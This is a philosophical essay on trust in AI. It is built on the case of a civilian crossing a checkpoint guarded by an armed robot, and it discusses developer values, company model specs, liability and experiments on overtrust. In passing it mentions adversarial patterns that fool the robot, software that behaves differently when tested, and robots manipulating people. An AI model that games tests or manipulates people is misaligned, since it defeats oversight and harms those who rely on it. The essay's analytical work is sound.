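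The unquestioning attitude saves effort by removing checks, which also makes it risky when somebody is planning an attack. Nguyen observes that complicated technology can change without its users knowing, so people who let a search engine guide their attention may not notice when it starts to guide them differently. Similarly, a soldier who has stopped looking at the robot's screen could miss a change after a software update. He might have spotted the insurgent's trick in his first week, but by the tenth he may have stopped checking, like the people who over-rely on machines in experiments.

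Nguyen also argues that we feel betrayed by things we have made part of how we think and act, which is why a failing memory can seem like a traitor while a collapsing bookshelf is only annoying. On this account, the soldier could feel betrayed by the robot he has worked with for months, but the resident probably couldn't. Nguyen says that we may be furious when a distant official mishandles a visa application, but we don't feel betrayed. This seems to miss something important about the resident's case. It was the army that made the robot part of her life, and that might give her more to resent than the soldier has.

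### Trust or compliance

The resident loses something by staying at home, because the bakery will soon replace her. The formula left this loss out. If the loss is *c*, crossing is the better choice when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*c*, or equivalently when *p* > (*L* − *c*)/(*G* + *L*). The table keeps *G* at 1 and *L* at 99.

| Cost of staying at home | Chance of success needed | Is the robot under attack (97.91%) good enough? |
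|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 99% | No |
| 2 | above 97% | Yes |
| 50 | above 49% | Yes |
| 99 | above 0% | Yes, and so is nearly any other robot |

The robot is equally dangerous in every row, but relying on it becomes reasonable for the resident as her situation gets worse. The army could make it reasonable by closing the only other road. If a good reason to rely were enough to ground trust, the army would then have given her grounds to trust its robot by trapping her, which is absurd. The formula combines evidence about the robot with facts about her needs, and Marušić's argument implies that only the evidence bears on trust.

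Someone who wants to ground trust in the user's reasons can respond by setting aside the user's needs and asking whether her evidence would justify crossing if she could stay at home without losing anything. It would with a failure rate of 0.1%, but not with 2.09%, however badly she needs the money. The test is sensible, although it still requires putting a value on her life and wages. It also distinguishes someone who crosses because the robot is good enough from someone who crosses because she has to eat, even though they look the same from outside.

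People can recognise when they rely on something they don't trust. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little confidence in AI systems and criticised them for shallow reasoning and invented facts, but still relied on them heavily. One student explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Nguyen quotes a manual that tells trail runners never to trust wooden bridges and stiles, and to slow down and hold on to something when they have to use them.

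Complying is different from relying. People comply when they do what the robot or the army demands because of what will happen otherwise. A man who puts his hands up in front of a robot he expects to shoot him anyway is complying, but he isn't relying on it for anything. The resident does both. She stops at the line because the robot may fire if she doesn't, and she steps forward when the light turns green because she expects it won't fire if she does.

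Having no alternative gives her a reason to comply, and usually a reason to rely, but no reason to trust. On Ryan's account, she can't trust the robot if she is pessimistic about what it will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that trust may not be plausible between people who feel only antagonism toward each other. Good evidence could change her expectations and justify predictive trust. But she would have a claim to safe passage only if she also had a relationship or role of the kind Cogley and Lord discuss. Ryan and Al would tell her to address that claim to people.

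The army seems to owe the resident more care than it owes a tourist who walks up to the robot out of curiosity. The tourist has accepted some of the risk, while the resident accepted none because the army left her no other way to work.

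## The developer's values as the ground

On both Ryan's and Al's views, the resident should take her claim to people. The people who designed and trained the checkpoint robot are among those with the most influence over what it does. If they are decent and careful and wanted the robot to spare her, perhaps that makes it reasonable for her to walk up to it. She has never met them, but most drivers also rely on their brakes without having met the engineers who designed them.

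### From the machine to the people who made it

Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*. They argue that when people say they trust a device, they are extending interpersonal trust to it by analogy. People accept an output because they trust the process that produced it, and they trust the process because they trust the people who organised it. Designers in turn depend on producers and regulators, so their trust extends across a network of people. Like Ryan, Caltagirone and colleagues think that calling the machine itself trustworthy hides its makers' responsibility.

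That last point is sound, but it doesn't show that trust in a machine is really trust in its makers. A shopkeeper may despise a firm but trust its lock because thieves have failed to open it for forty years, and engineers she admires may build a bad lock. A machine that learned its behaviour from data may behave very differently from what its makers wanted. Caltagirone and colleagues also hold that AI systems are trustworthy if they preserve the relationship of trust between user and programmer, but the resident never had such a relationship.

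Developers' values affect the machine even when nobody writes them down. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers choose the training data, the labels and the possible outputs, and that they often have to trade accuracy against explainability. Algorithms that detect skin cancer have matched or beaten doctors in tests, yet some do significantly worse on dark skin. A company that tested only on the patients it had in mind could have missed this.

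At the checkpoint, somebody had to decide how sure the robot must be before it fires. Let *q* be the probability that the person approaching is an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker who gets through kills one soldier, that a mistaken shot kills one civilian, and that the developer counts a civilian's death as *v* times as bad as a soldier's. The expected harm is (1 − *q*)*v* if the robot fires and *q* if it waits, so firing does less harm when

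*q* > *v*/(1 + *v*).

A developer who counts the two deaths equally (*v* = 1) will have the robot fire whenever *q* is above 50%. If *v* is 9, the threshold rises to 90%, and if *v* is 1/9, it falls to 10%. All three robots could have the same cameras and be equally good at telling bakers from bombers. The resident could study how well the software estimates *q* without learning which of the three robots she was facing.

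Zanotti and colleagues conclude that trust in AI requires more than reliability. They look for the extra element in features of the system and its use, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight, rather than in the makers' goodwill. They treat trust in AI as a different notion from trust in people, but the two share a core, since in both cases the trustor is vulnerable and wants some guarantee beyond a good record. Someone on a rickety ladder has this guarantee because the colleague holding the ladder is morally obliged not to let go on purpose. With an AI system, the guarantee comes from the ethical constraints that people have built into it.

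If the developer's values leave such traces, an inspector could check for them directly, for instance by reading the firing threshold, without asking whether the developer was kind. The developer's values would then be only evidence about the robot, most useful for cases that no inspector has thought of. A company that cares about civilians is more likely to have asked what the robot will do when somebody runs from a falling wall, and to correct the robot if the answer is bad.

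### Good parts and an unjust whole

Fei Song argues in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) that nothing can be trustworthy without goodwill, but that we can still call an AI system trustworthy if we consider the whole network around it. The technology has to be reliable, and the designers, companies and institutions involved have to be trustworthy. In *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI* (2024), Song adds that the people must meet their commitments out of goodwill, and that there must be "well-established social systems" for the use of AI.

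Song's account gives the resident someone who could wish her well, but Kelp and Simion find two problems with it. One is that it implies that networks can betray us. They find this no more plausible than the claim that machines can, which is the implication Song objects to in Kelp and Simion's account. Song could answer that a network betrays people only through its human members, who can betray.

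Their other objection is harder to answer. A network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it has perfect goodwill and every machine in it is reliable. Suppose the developer trained the robot's document reader on papers from the national archive, which had lost the records of the resident's district in a fire. The army wants to avoid wrongful arrests, so it has the robot send anyone whose papers it can't match to a human inspector. The robot does this without error, but people from the resident's district now wait an hour at the checkpoint while everyone else gets through in two minutes. They would be right not to trust this arrangement to treat them fairly, even though nobody wished them harm.

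Even people of goodwill who would fix the problem as soon as they heard of it might not hear of it for years if only the people in the slow queue notice it. Song's condition about social systems may do better, provided that "well-established" means fair and not merely settled, since a military occupation can be settled without being fair. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, rethink the network account using lexical thresholds. In general, a lexical threshold is a minimum that gains elsewhere can't make up for. If fair treatment of each district were such a minimum, no amount of kindness or accuracy could compensate for the hour's wait. The resident's trust would then rest partly on that minimum, which an army could meet without any goodwill toward her.

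### Competence and alignment

People can be wrong about a developer's skill or its aims. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) distinguish competence trust from alignment trust. Competence trust is a user's trust that an assistant can do what it is supposed to do and won't do what it isn't. Alignment trust is the user's trust that the assistant, its developers or both have the right motives and commitments toward the user, so that the technology fits the user's preferences, interests and values. Gabriel and colleagues use "trust" broadly enough to cover trust in both the assistant and its developer. By the developer they mean mainly the organisation, because users can hardly discover the motives of individual engineers.

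Two of their examples show how alignment trust can go wrong. In one, a medical assistant has learned from a forum where amateurs discuss their illnesses, and it gives convincing but unsafe advice. Its developer may have meant well, but a more careful one would have protected the patient. In the other, a travel assistant that the user thinks of as a friend favours hotels and airlines that have paid for the privilege. The assistant does exactly what its developer wants, so the traveller needs a developer with different aims.

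Companies have reasons to satisfy their users, who may otherwise leave, but they also have other goals. Gabriel and colleagues contrast them with doctors, who generally share their patients' goal of health and work within a long tradition of professional norms. Users also know much less than developers about what a system optimises for, so they may be unable to tell whether their alignment trust is justified.

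Gabriel and colleagues focus on users and mention only briefly that a broader discussion would include everyone else. At the checkpoint, the developer's customer is the army. A robot that fitted the army's preferences perfectly might record the resident's movements and fire when it was only 10% sure she was an attacker. The army's alignment trust in the developer would be fully justified, even though the resident would have even more reason to be afraid.

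### What developers owe the people who depend on them

Goodwill can disappear when a company changes hands. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) asks instead what developers owe their users. A fiduciary, such as the trustee of an estate, makes judgements about interests that are central to someone else's welfare and that the person can't adequately protect. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants are often in this position. They still control an assistant's behaviour, memory and persona after people start using it. Users can't see the training data or tests, and over months they come to depend on the developer to look after the system well.

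Such control isn't enough, since employers have it over their employees without being fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also undertake, openly or by implication, to act in the other person's interest, and that person must reasonably rely on the undertaking. According to Lange, developers give this undertaking through their designs. A company that builds an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user invites the user to rely on the company's judgement, regardless of its terms of service.

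Lange derives four duties from this:

- **Loyalty:** The developer must not put its own interests above the user's.
- **Care:** It must exercise informed judgement, which includes finding out about harms that users can't see for themselves.
- **Candour:** It must tell users what they need to know to protect their interests, including any important change to the system.
- **Good faith:** It may use its control only for purposes consistent with the relationship that the user entered.

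A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from has been disloyal even if the venture succeeds. Similarly, a company that earns more by keeping users engaged has a conflict of interest whenever more engagement would not be good for the user. It must remove the conflict if it can. Otherwise it must keep the conflict from influencing its judgement, and if it can't do that either, it must stop the activity.

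Good faith also rules out some well-meant decisions. Lange imagines a developer who decides that users would be better off with an assistant that resists them more often. The developer announces the change, explains why and expects to lose money. It has been loyal and candid, and it may be right, but users never authorised it to impose its own view of what is good for them.

On this account, users are entitled to expect good behaviour from the developer, not just hope for it. This would suit the soldier fairly well. If the company changed how long the robot waits before firing, candour would require it to tell him beforehand. An undisclosed change could get him killed. Lange cites research on an undisclosed update to the companion app Replika, after which the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold.

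The resident's position is different, and Lange leaves open what follows for people who did not choose to use a system. She is more vulnerable to the developer's choices than most users are, and she can't opt out by cancelling a subscription. But the developer undertook to act in the army's interest, not hers, and loyalty to the army could count against her, as a lawyer's loyalty to a client counts against the other side. Good faith allows a developer to change a system to protect third parties, but she needs the developer to be required to do so. The duty of care might even make things worse for her, because a developer who must detect hidden harms has to watch people more closely, as Lange admits.

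She probably has a better claim under a more ordinary duty. Anyone who puts something dangerous in a public road owes some care to the people who have to pass it, even without having promised them anything. Both the army and the company have that duty, and it doesn't depend on either of them caring about her interests.

### Five links between the developer's values and the robot

Suppose the resident decides to base her trust on the developer's values anyway. For this to work, five things have to be true:

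1. The developer has good values.
2. It states them truthfully.
3. It succeeds in building them into the robot.
4. It keeps to them under commercial or state pressure.
5. The army that deploys the robot does not override them.

Say that each has a 90% chance of being true, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all five are true is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

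The resident may be quite confident of each link and still have little more than an even chance that the whole chain holds. For the chain to reach the 99% she needed earlier, each link would need a probability of about 99.8%. Even a perfect developer would not be enough, because if the first three links were certain, the other two would still limit the total to 81%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a conscientious company is likely to do better on several links at once. The chance that all five links held would be 90% if they always failed together and 50% if no two ever did. The 59% figure measures how far the developer's values alone can support the resident's confidence. It is not her chance of getting across alive, because a company that cares nothing for her might still build a safe robot for fear of lawsuits.

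Some links are easier to examine than others. The second depends on the developer's honesty, and Volkswagen broke it by advertising clean diesel cars whose software reduced emissions when it detected a test. *Trusting as a Moral Act* (2025) holds that a system's trustworthiness depends both on its technical capacities and on how honestly the people behind it represent them. The third link depends on whether training instils the values a developer states, which researchers can test in AI models. On the fourth, developers and armies have already quarrelled over what a machine may do. Gabriel and colleagues warn that a company gains in reputation as soon as it signs up to a set of principles but faces few concrete consequences if it later ignores them.

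Changing a single setting can break the fifth link. A developer that valued civilians' lives might deliver the robot with a firing threshold of 90%, and an officer who had just lost two soldiers might lower it to 40%. The developer's values would not have changed, but they would no longer determine when the robot fires.

Even if all five links hold, the resident can still be exposed to an enemy. The insurgent's paint pattern works on a robot whatever its makers intended. Good values help only indirectly, because a developer who has them is more likely to have hired people to attack the robot before selling it, and to repair the weakness once somebody finds it. The insurgent can also attack the links themselves by bribing an engineer or stealing an officer's password.

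### What companies have promised in writing

Three AI companies have published statements of how they want their models to behave. These statements show what a developer might offer someone in the resident's position, although the companies did not write them with checkpoint robots in mind.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describes the character and values the company wants its model Claude to have. It distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude should act on (Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users) from everyone else. A business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. The resident would be on the other side. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and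 the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood in 2025, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. One of its aims is to prevent serious harm to users or others. Text that a model comes across, such as a web page or a file, has no authority by default. A robot built on this pattern might have a rule against harming a resident, but if she shouted at it to stop, it would treat her words as information, not as an order. This would frustrate her, but an insurgent could exploit a robot that took orders from passers-by.

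In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it had not yet used to train any model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, presents the code as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). It is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

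The rule about failing could help the resident a lot. If the robot had orders to clear the queue by noon and a rule against firing on unarmed people, it would have to miss the deadline rather than shoot. Human control helps her less, because the humans in control belong to the army. A soldier could stop the robot if it was about to shoot her by mistake. But if an officer had ordered it to treat everyone from her district as a threat, a robot that always accepted human control would obey.

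Anyone can check the wording of these statements. If the public can use a model, outsiders can also compare what the company wrote with what the model does, although they usually can't see how the company used the text in training. When Microsoft released its draft, there was no model to compare it with. If the army allowed no outside tests of the checkpoint robot, the resident could check only that the developer had published a promise.

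### If she rejects the developer's values

The resident might believe such a promise and still dislike it. Lord's point that foreign soldiers and local civilians may hold very different values also applies to foreign engineers. If the developer's values are sincere, they help her predict what the robot will do even if she rejects them. For example, if the developer admits that it puts soldiers' lives first, she knows to keep her distance. As with the foreign soldiers, agreement about not shooting unarmed people may be enough for trust. But then she is trusting the developer to keep that one commitment, and its other values matter only if they make it more likely to break it.

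In *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, Stamboliev (2026) proposes shifting the focus from AI users to protecting citizens and their interests. That would include many people who are affected by systems they never use. But it helps the resident only if somebody counts her as a citizen. She has no vote in the country that sent the robot, so she has no democratic means of making its government protect her.

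Law, audits and liability could in principle work without shared values. Gabriel and colleagues observe that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust, and that documentation can in some cases largely replace direct trust in developers. The developer's claims have to be precise enough to be proved false. "Our robot respects civilians" is too vague, but an auditor can try to refute the claim that "in daylight, our robot fires on fewer than one unarmed person in a million." As Gabriel and colleagues note, though, failing to refute a claim doesn't prove it.

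An audit mainly helps with the second and third links, because it can show whether the developer described the robot truthfully and built it successfully. Lange's standard for independent reviewers of assistants would also suit the auditor, who should have no commercial relationship with the developer, see its data and cost estimates, and have the authority to publish the findings. The resident would still have to trust the auditor, but only to count correctly and report honestly, and people who disagree about the occupation could accept the same count of the dead.

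Liability makes it expensive for a developer to act as one with bad values would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a repair costs the developer 3 million and would prevent six wrongful shootings. If the developer has to compensate every family, a company that cares only about money will make the repair once compensation exceeds 500,000 per death. If only one family in ten wins its case, each award would have to exceed 5 million. In an occupied town, far fewer families might win, since they may have to sue in the occupier's courts and the army may keep the robot's logs secret.

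Responsibility can also be unclear when one party makes a system and another deploys it. Gabriel and colleagues point out that a company that makes a general model may not foresee what others will do with it, while the company or agency that deploys it may not be able to see how it works. That would make it easier for the army and the developer to blame each other. Caltagirone and colleagues want legal scholars to examine how far existing European liability rules can deal with AI, and think new regulation should concentrate on problems of reliability, not on increasing people's trust. The European Union's AI Act wouldn't help the resident, because it excludes systems that are exclusively for military purposes. *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI* (2025) argues more generally that technical and legal measures are too narrow to deal with the social complexity of AI.

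Law can still give the resident a claim to be spared, which neither a kind developer nor a good safety record can. If the law forbids the army to fire on unarmed civilians, she has this claim even if she and everyone involved with the robot despise each other, and whether or not any court will enforce it. But without enforcement, the claim gives her little reason to expect that the robot won't shoot.

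## What experiments and surveys find about why people trust machines

As she walks up to the checkpoint robot, the resident may be thinking about its voice rather than the law or the developer. Or she may be thinking about her sister, who crossed an hour ago and said it was fine. Psychologists have spent decades studying how such things affect trust in machines. Their results show what causes people to trust machines, but don't establish what would justify that trust.

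Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that engineers can make a system safe but can't program trust into it, because people form impressions from whatever cues they have, including irrelevant ones. Research on these impressions can still show whether people respond to a proposed ground for trust at all. If nobody noticed who built a machine, a developer's good values might justify trust in its robots without leading anyone to trust them.

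### The robot's record

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) found 29 studies of trust in robots from 1996 to 2010. Eleven had experimental results that could be combined. The usual measure for combining such results is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation.

| What the experimenters varied | Studies | Average effect on trust (*d*) |
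|---|---|---|
| The robot's performance, such as its reliability | 2 | 0.71 |
| Its other attributes, such as its personality or how close it was | 8 | 0.47 |
| The task, the team and the surroundings | 5 | 0.47 |
| Characteristics of the person | 2 | −0.02 |

If trust scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.71 means that the average person with the better-performing robot trusted it more than about 76% of the people with the worse one trusted theirs. The 0.71 comes from only two experiments, though they agreed closely. The two experiments on personal characteristics disagreed so much (0.01 and −0.88) that their average means little. In correlational studies, performance was again the best predictor of trust (*r* = 0.34), but it accounted for only about 12% of the variation.

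*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a later update, kept the division into robot, person and context and added factors to each. According to Everett and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues found that performance also predicted trust in other kinds of AI. Performance mattered relatively more for automated vehicles and general algorithms than for social robots and chatbots.

These results suggest that users' reasons affect their trust, at least when those reasons support a prediction. They can't show whether performance affects trust more than the developer's values do, because the categories in the 2011 analysis don't include who built the robot. Most of the researchers also measured trust only once, by asking people after a single session, whereas the resident has crossed two hundred times.

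People's own experience of a machine seems to affect their trust more than what others tell them about it. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of people using a chatbot for computer security tasks, describes an earlier experiment in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but much less once they had seen how accurate it really was. If the same holds at the checkpoint, the army's published test results will matter most to people who have never crossed it.

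People can also draw the wrong lesson from what they see. They quickly lose trust in a system that makes mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. If the robot mistook a loaf for a pistol, the resident might stop trusting it altogether. But the tasks that are difficult for machines differ from those that are difficult for people, and a robot that never confuses loaves with pistols might still misjudge a running woman.

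A mistake can also lower trust in machines that didn't make it. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, US Air Force researchers and their colleagues studied a "pull-down effect", in which pilots' trust in one drone affects their trust in the whole system. Experienced pilots could still tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones. For the resident, the pull-down effect could be good reasoning, because if every patrol robot in town runs the same software, a wrongful shooting at another checkpoint is evidence about the robot at hers.

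### Capable or ethical

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people use words related to trust and found four groups of meanings: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) explains that the first two make up performance trust (which Malle and Ullman have also called capacity trust) and the last two make up moral trust. People tend to care more about performance than morality in machines, but about both in other people. However, a weapon's accuracy may be no evidence of whether it will hold fire when law or morality requires it.

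Claessens and Everett compared 20 AI systems and found that ratings of both performance and morality were associated with overall trust. Performance predicted trust better for systems such as Google Maps, while morality predicted it better for systems such as autonomous killer drones. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett question the assumption that a more intelligent machine will be a more moral one, and found that improving either quality made an AI seem more trustworthy. Showing that its robots shoot accurately may therefore not be enough for an army to win people's trust.

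This is evidence against the view that people only have predictive trust in machines. Ryan can still reply that people who judge a drone's morals are making a mistake, but the mistake would be a common one. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things for mind and morality. They thought the AI systems had little capacity for feeling and a low to moderate capacity for thought and action, but rated their moral agency higher than either. Many people apparently think a machine's conduct can be right or wrong even if it doesn't have much of a mind, which is close to what Simion and Kelp say about obligations that come from functions.

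A low moral rating is harder to interpret. Someone who calls a killer drone unethical may be judging how it is disposed to act, the army that sent it or the idea of letting machines kill. All three opinions produce the same low score, so the ratings can't show whether people object to the machine's dispositions or to the values of the people behind it.

*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) asked people in Africa to describe briefly, in their own words, what trust meant to them, without mentioning AI. One person distinguished believing that someone is "good and honest and will not harm me" from believing that something is safe and reliable, which is close to the philosophers' distinction between trust and reliance. Others applied a single idea of trust to both people and machines, and one spoke of a truthful relationship with "someone or something that can't lie".

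### Machines that take one's side

A machine can behave well by somebody's standards and still have different priorities from the person who depends on it. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), 89 people teamed up with five software agents in an imagined hostage rescue. Each agent gave advice on what to do when entering the building and was designed to resemble the participant's own values to a different degree. People gave higher trust scores to the agents whose values they rated as more like their own. Trust may also partly explain the similarity ratings, since people may decide that an agent they already trust must share their values.

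Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied whether a robot pursued its own priorities or its human partner's. In two experiments, 54 people searched a simulated town for threats with the robot's help. One version of the robot assumed that its partner shared its priorities, another learned the partner's priorities but kept pursuing its own, and a third learned and adopted them. Adopting people's priorities made no clear difference to trust when the robot began with a good estimate of them. When it began without one, people trusted the version that adopted their priorities more and thought it performed better, although the teams did no better by objective measures.

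A robot can gain trust by sharing its partner's goals, even if its measured performance stays the same. This could be reasonable, because shared goals matter most in situations new to both partners, and a score on a familiar task wouldn't measure that benefit.

At the checkpoint, though, the robot's values are most likely to match the soldier's. Everett and colleagues report that people trust a self-driving car that protects its passengers more than one that protects pedestrians, at least when they imagine being the passengers. People are also less likely to see an AI system's unfair decision as unjust if it benefits them. By the same reasoning, the soldier might most trust the robot with the 10% firing threshold. Matching values may therefore explain why each side in a contested setting trusts a machine, but it can't give both sides a reason to trust the same one.

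### Who is behind the machine

If trust in a machine were really trust in its makers, people who saw identical behaviour should trust the machine more or less depending on who they thought built it. Few experiments test this directly, but some older research comes close.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and their colleagues showed that people apply social rules to computers. People rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for their opinion than when a different one did. Nass and Moon (2000) argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people do this without thinking, since they deny that computers deserve politeness. In *Source Orientation in Human-Computer Interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) tested whether people were really responding to the programmer. All participants had the same session at a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the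 computer and others with its programmer. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that not everyone was thinking of the programmer.

That counts against Caltagirone and colleagues' view that people who trust a device are extending their trust in people to it, at least as a description of how people think. It doesn't affect the claim that people *ought* to think about the makers. The participants also had little at stake, and people who had just watched a robot shoot someone might soon start thinking about its makers.

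Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, varied whether people thought a person was operating the robot. They invited 33 people, one at a time, to a house where a robot called Pepper helped them look after an absent friend's cat. An experimenter controlled Pepper throughout, but the researchers told 16 participants that the robot was acting on its own, and showed the other 17 the control room and the person in it.

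People who believed that Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere than people who knew about the operator did (6.36 against 5.16 out of 7). The two groups did not differ significantly in how capable, reliable and ethical they rated it, or in how they behaved. When Pepper asked for an identity document, 13 of the 16 who believed it was autonomous showed one, as did 12 of the 17 who knew about the operator.

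The difference in sincerity makes some sense, because the friendly words of a robot controlled by an operator are the operator's, but it may be due to chance. Testing four ratings at the usual 5% level gives almost a one-in-five chance that at least one will look significant by luck (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19, if they are independent). With groups this small, the experiment would also often miss a real difference smaller than about one standard deviation, so it can't rule out that knowing about an operator has a moderate effect on trust.

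Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) used larger samples and a case much closer to the checkpoint in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Their participants read about a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul. A vehicle approaches at high speed with a known insurgent at the wheel. The drone destroys it, killing the four people inside and five children playing near the road. Some participants read that the drone was human-operated, and others that it was autonomous. The researchers put the same questions to 239 people working for the Dutch Ministry of Defence and 294 civilians recruited online. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

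| Statement | Defence staff: human-operated | Defence staff: autonomous | Online civilians: human-operated | Online civilians: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone can be trusted to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 | 43 | 40–42 |
| Its actions worry me | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| The drone is to blame | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

The autonomous columns combine two versions of the story. In one, the drone weighs the pros and cons of several options before it attacks. Trust was almost the same in both versions, so merely telling people that a machine deliberates may not persuade them that it has good judgement.

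The defence staff trusted the human-operated drone more, even though both drones had killed the same children. Perhaps they were thinking of operators they knew or of the training operators get. The online civilians trusted the two about equally but blamed the autonomous drone far more. This fits Ryan's worry that treating machines as trustworthy may let their makers avoid blame, although people can blame a drone and its makers at the same time.

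Neither experiment varied who built the machine. Chen and Sundar have studied how people's beliefs about a system's training data affect their trust in it. Their work comes a little closer to the developer, but it doesn't show what people think of the developer's aims. Of the twelve questionnaires that Everett and colleagues compare, two have separate sections on the system's developer, and one of these two includes the statement "The developers are trustworthy". If researchers combine such sections with the others into a single trust score, a good opinion of the developer counts as part of trust, so they can't test whether it causes trust.

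In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could show everyone the same film of the checkpoint robot, telling some viewers that a relief agency had designed it and others that the army's own contractor had. They could then ask what the robot would do if a woman ran toward it from a falling wall. If the answers depended on which designer viewers were told about, people would be using the developer's values as evidence about the robot's dispositions. The researchers could also ask who would have betrayed the woman if the robot fired. Viewers might predict the same behaviour whoever the designer was, and still feel that the relief agency had let her down more badly than the contractor.

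### Following a robot that has already failed

So far, people have seemed fairly sensitive to a robot's bad performance, but they may ignore it in an emergency. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building, and it guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. The robot pointed the way out, and all 26 participants followed it. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues write in *Overtrusting robots* that the participants did this instead of following the emergency signs.

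Thirteen of those people had just seen the robot fail, and all thirteen still followed it. If only 79% of people like them would follow it, the chance of that result would be just under 5% (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.047). So even this small sample is fair evidence that about four in five people or more would follow the robot in the same circumstances.

It is less clear that they trusted the robot. The corridor was smoky, they had little time to think, and they may have assumed that a robot guide could lead them to exits they didn't know about. They may also have trusted the university not to let a robot lead them into a fire. In that case, what looks like blind trust in a machine is partly reasonable trust in the people who deployed it, whereas the resident has no such assurance about the army.

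Salem and colleagues found something similar in a calmer setting. According to Aroyo and colleagues, a faulty robot made strange requests, and participants did most of what it asked, even when this damaged property or leaked information. They noticed the faults and rated the robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but complied anyway. Claessens and colleagues found the same split between attitude and behaviour in a study of moral advice across several cultures. People said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, yet changed their minds about equally in response to both. Miederer (2026) notes in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* that customers, too, still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones. This does not necessarily mean that they will ignore a machine's advice.

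This matters to the resident because the robot may classify her as an attacker and wait for the soldier to confirm, and her life would then depend on whether he overrules it. Everett and colleagues report that researchers have found people trusting AI too much on tasks that include telling enemy combatants from civilians. They also describe a simulated drone strike in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system had helped. In simulated flights, people made more errors with a machine's recommendations than without them, both by acting when they shouldn't have and by failing to act when they should have. A soldier at the stop switch protects the resident less than he seems to if he presses it only when the robot agrees with him.

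An attacker could exploit the same tendency. Booth and colleagues had a robot follow people into a place where it wasn't allowed. In earlier work, Aroyo and colleagues had a robot use the methods of confidence tricksters, and it got people to reveal sensitive personal information and to gamble money. The insurgent might not need to hack the checkpoint robot if he could send a friendly delivery robot to the barracks door. This danger comes from people's readiness to rely on robots in general, so even a perfect developer of checkpoint robots could do little about it.

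### What soldiers say they want

Soldiers may be more cautious in a survey than they would be in combat. Paul Lushenko's 2024 article, also called *Trust but Verify*, reports a survey of nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enhanced military technology in an imagined war with a powerful rival and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology randomly and independently, including its precision, how closely people supervised it and how many civilians died. This let him estimate how each feature affected trust without asking officers to explain their ratings.

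They trusted it more when its purpose was not lethal, when humans supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more if it spared civilians, protected their own forces, helped the mission and complied with international law. Complying with the law mattered to them even when the machine contributed more to the mission. They trusted it less without oversight, even if rivals such as China or Russia were adopting similar machines.

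These findings are more reassuring for the resident than the car experiments, because the officers' trust depended partly on how a machine treated people other than themselves. But one officer would accept civilian casualties if the machine saved "at least as many U.S. soldiers". That counts a civilian's death and a soldier's death equally, as does the developer whose robot fires whenever it is more than 50% sure. Lushenko later gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets, some of whom may one day choose the settings on a checkpoint robot. They were more willing than the officers to work with less accurate machines, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

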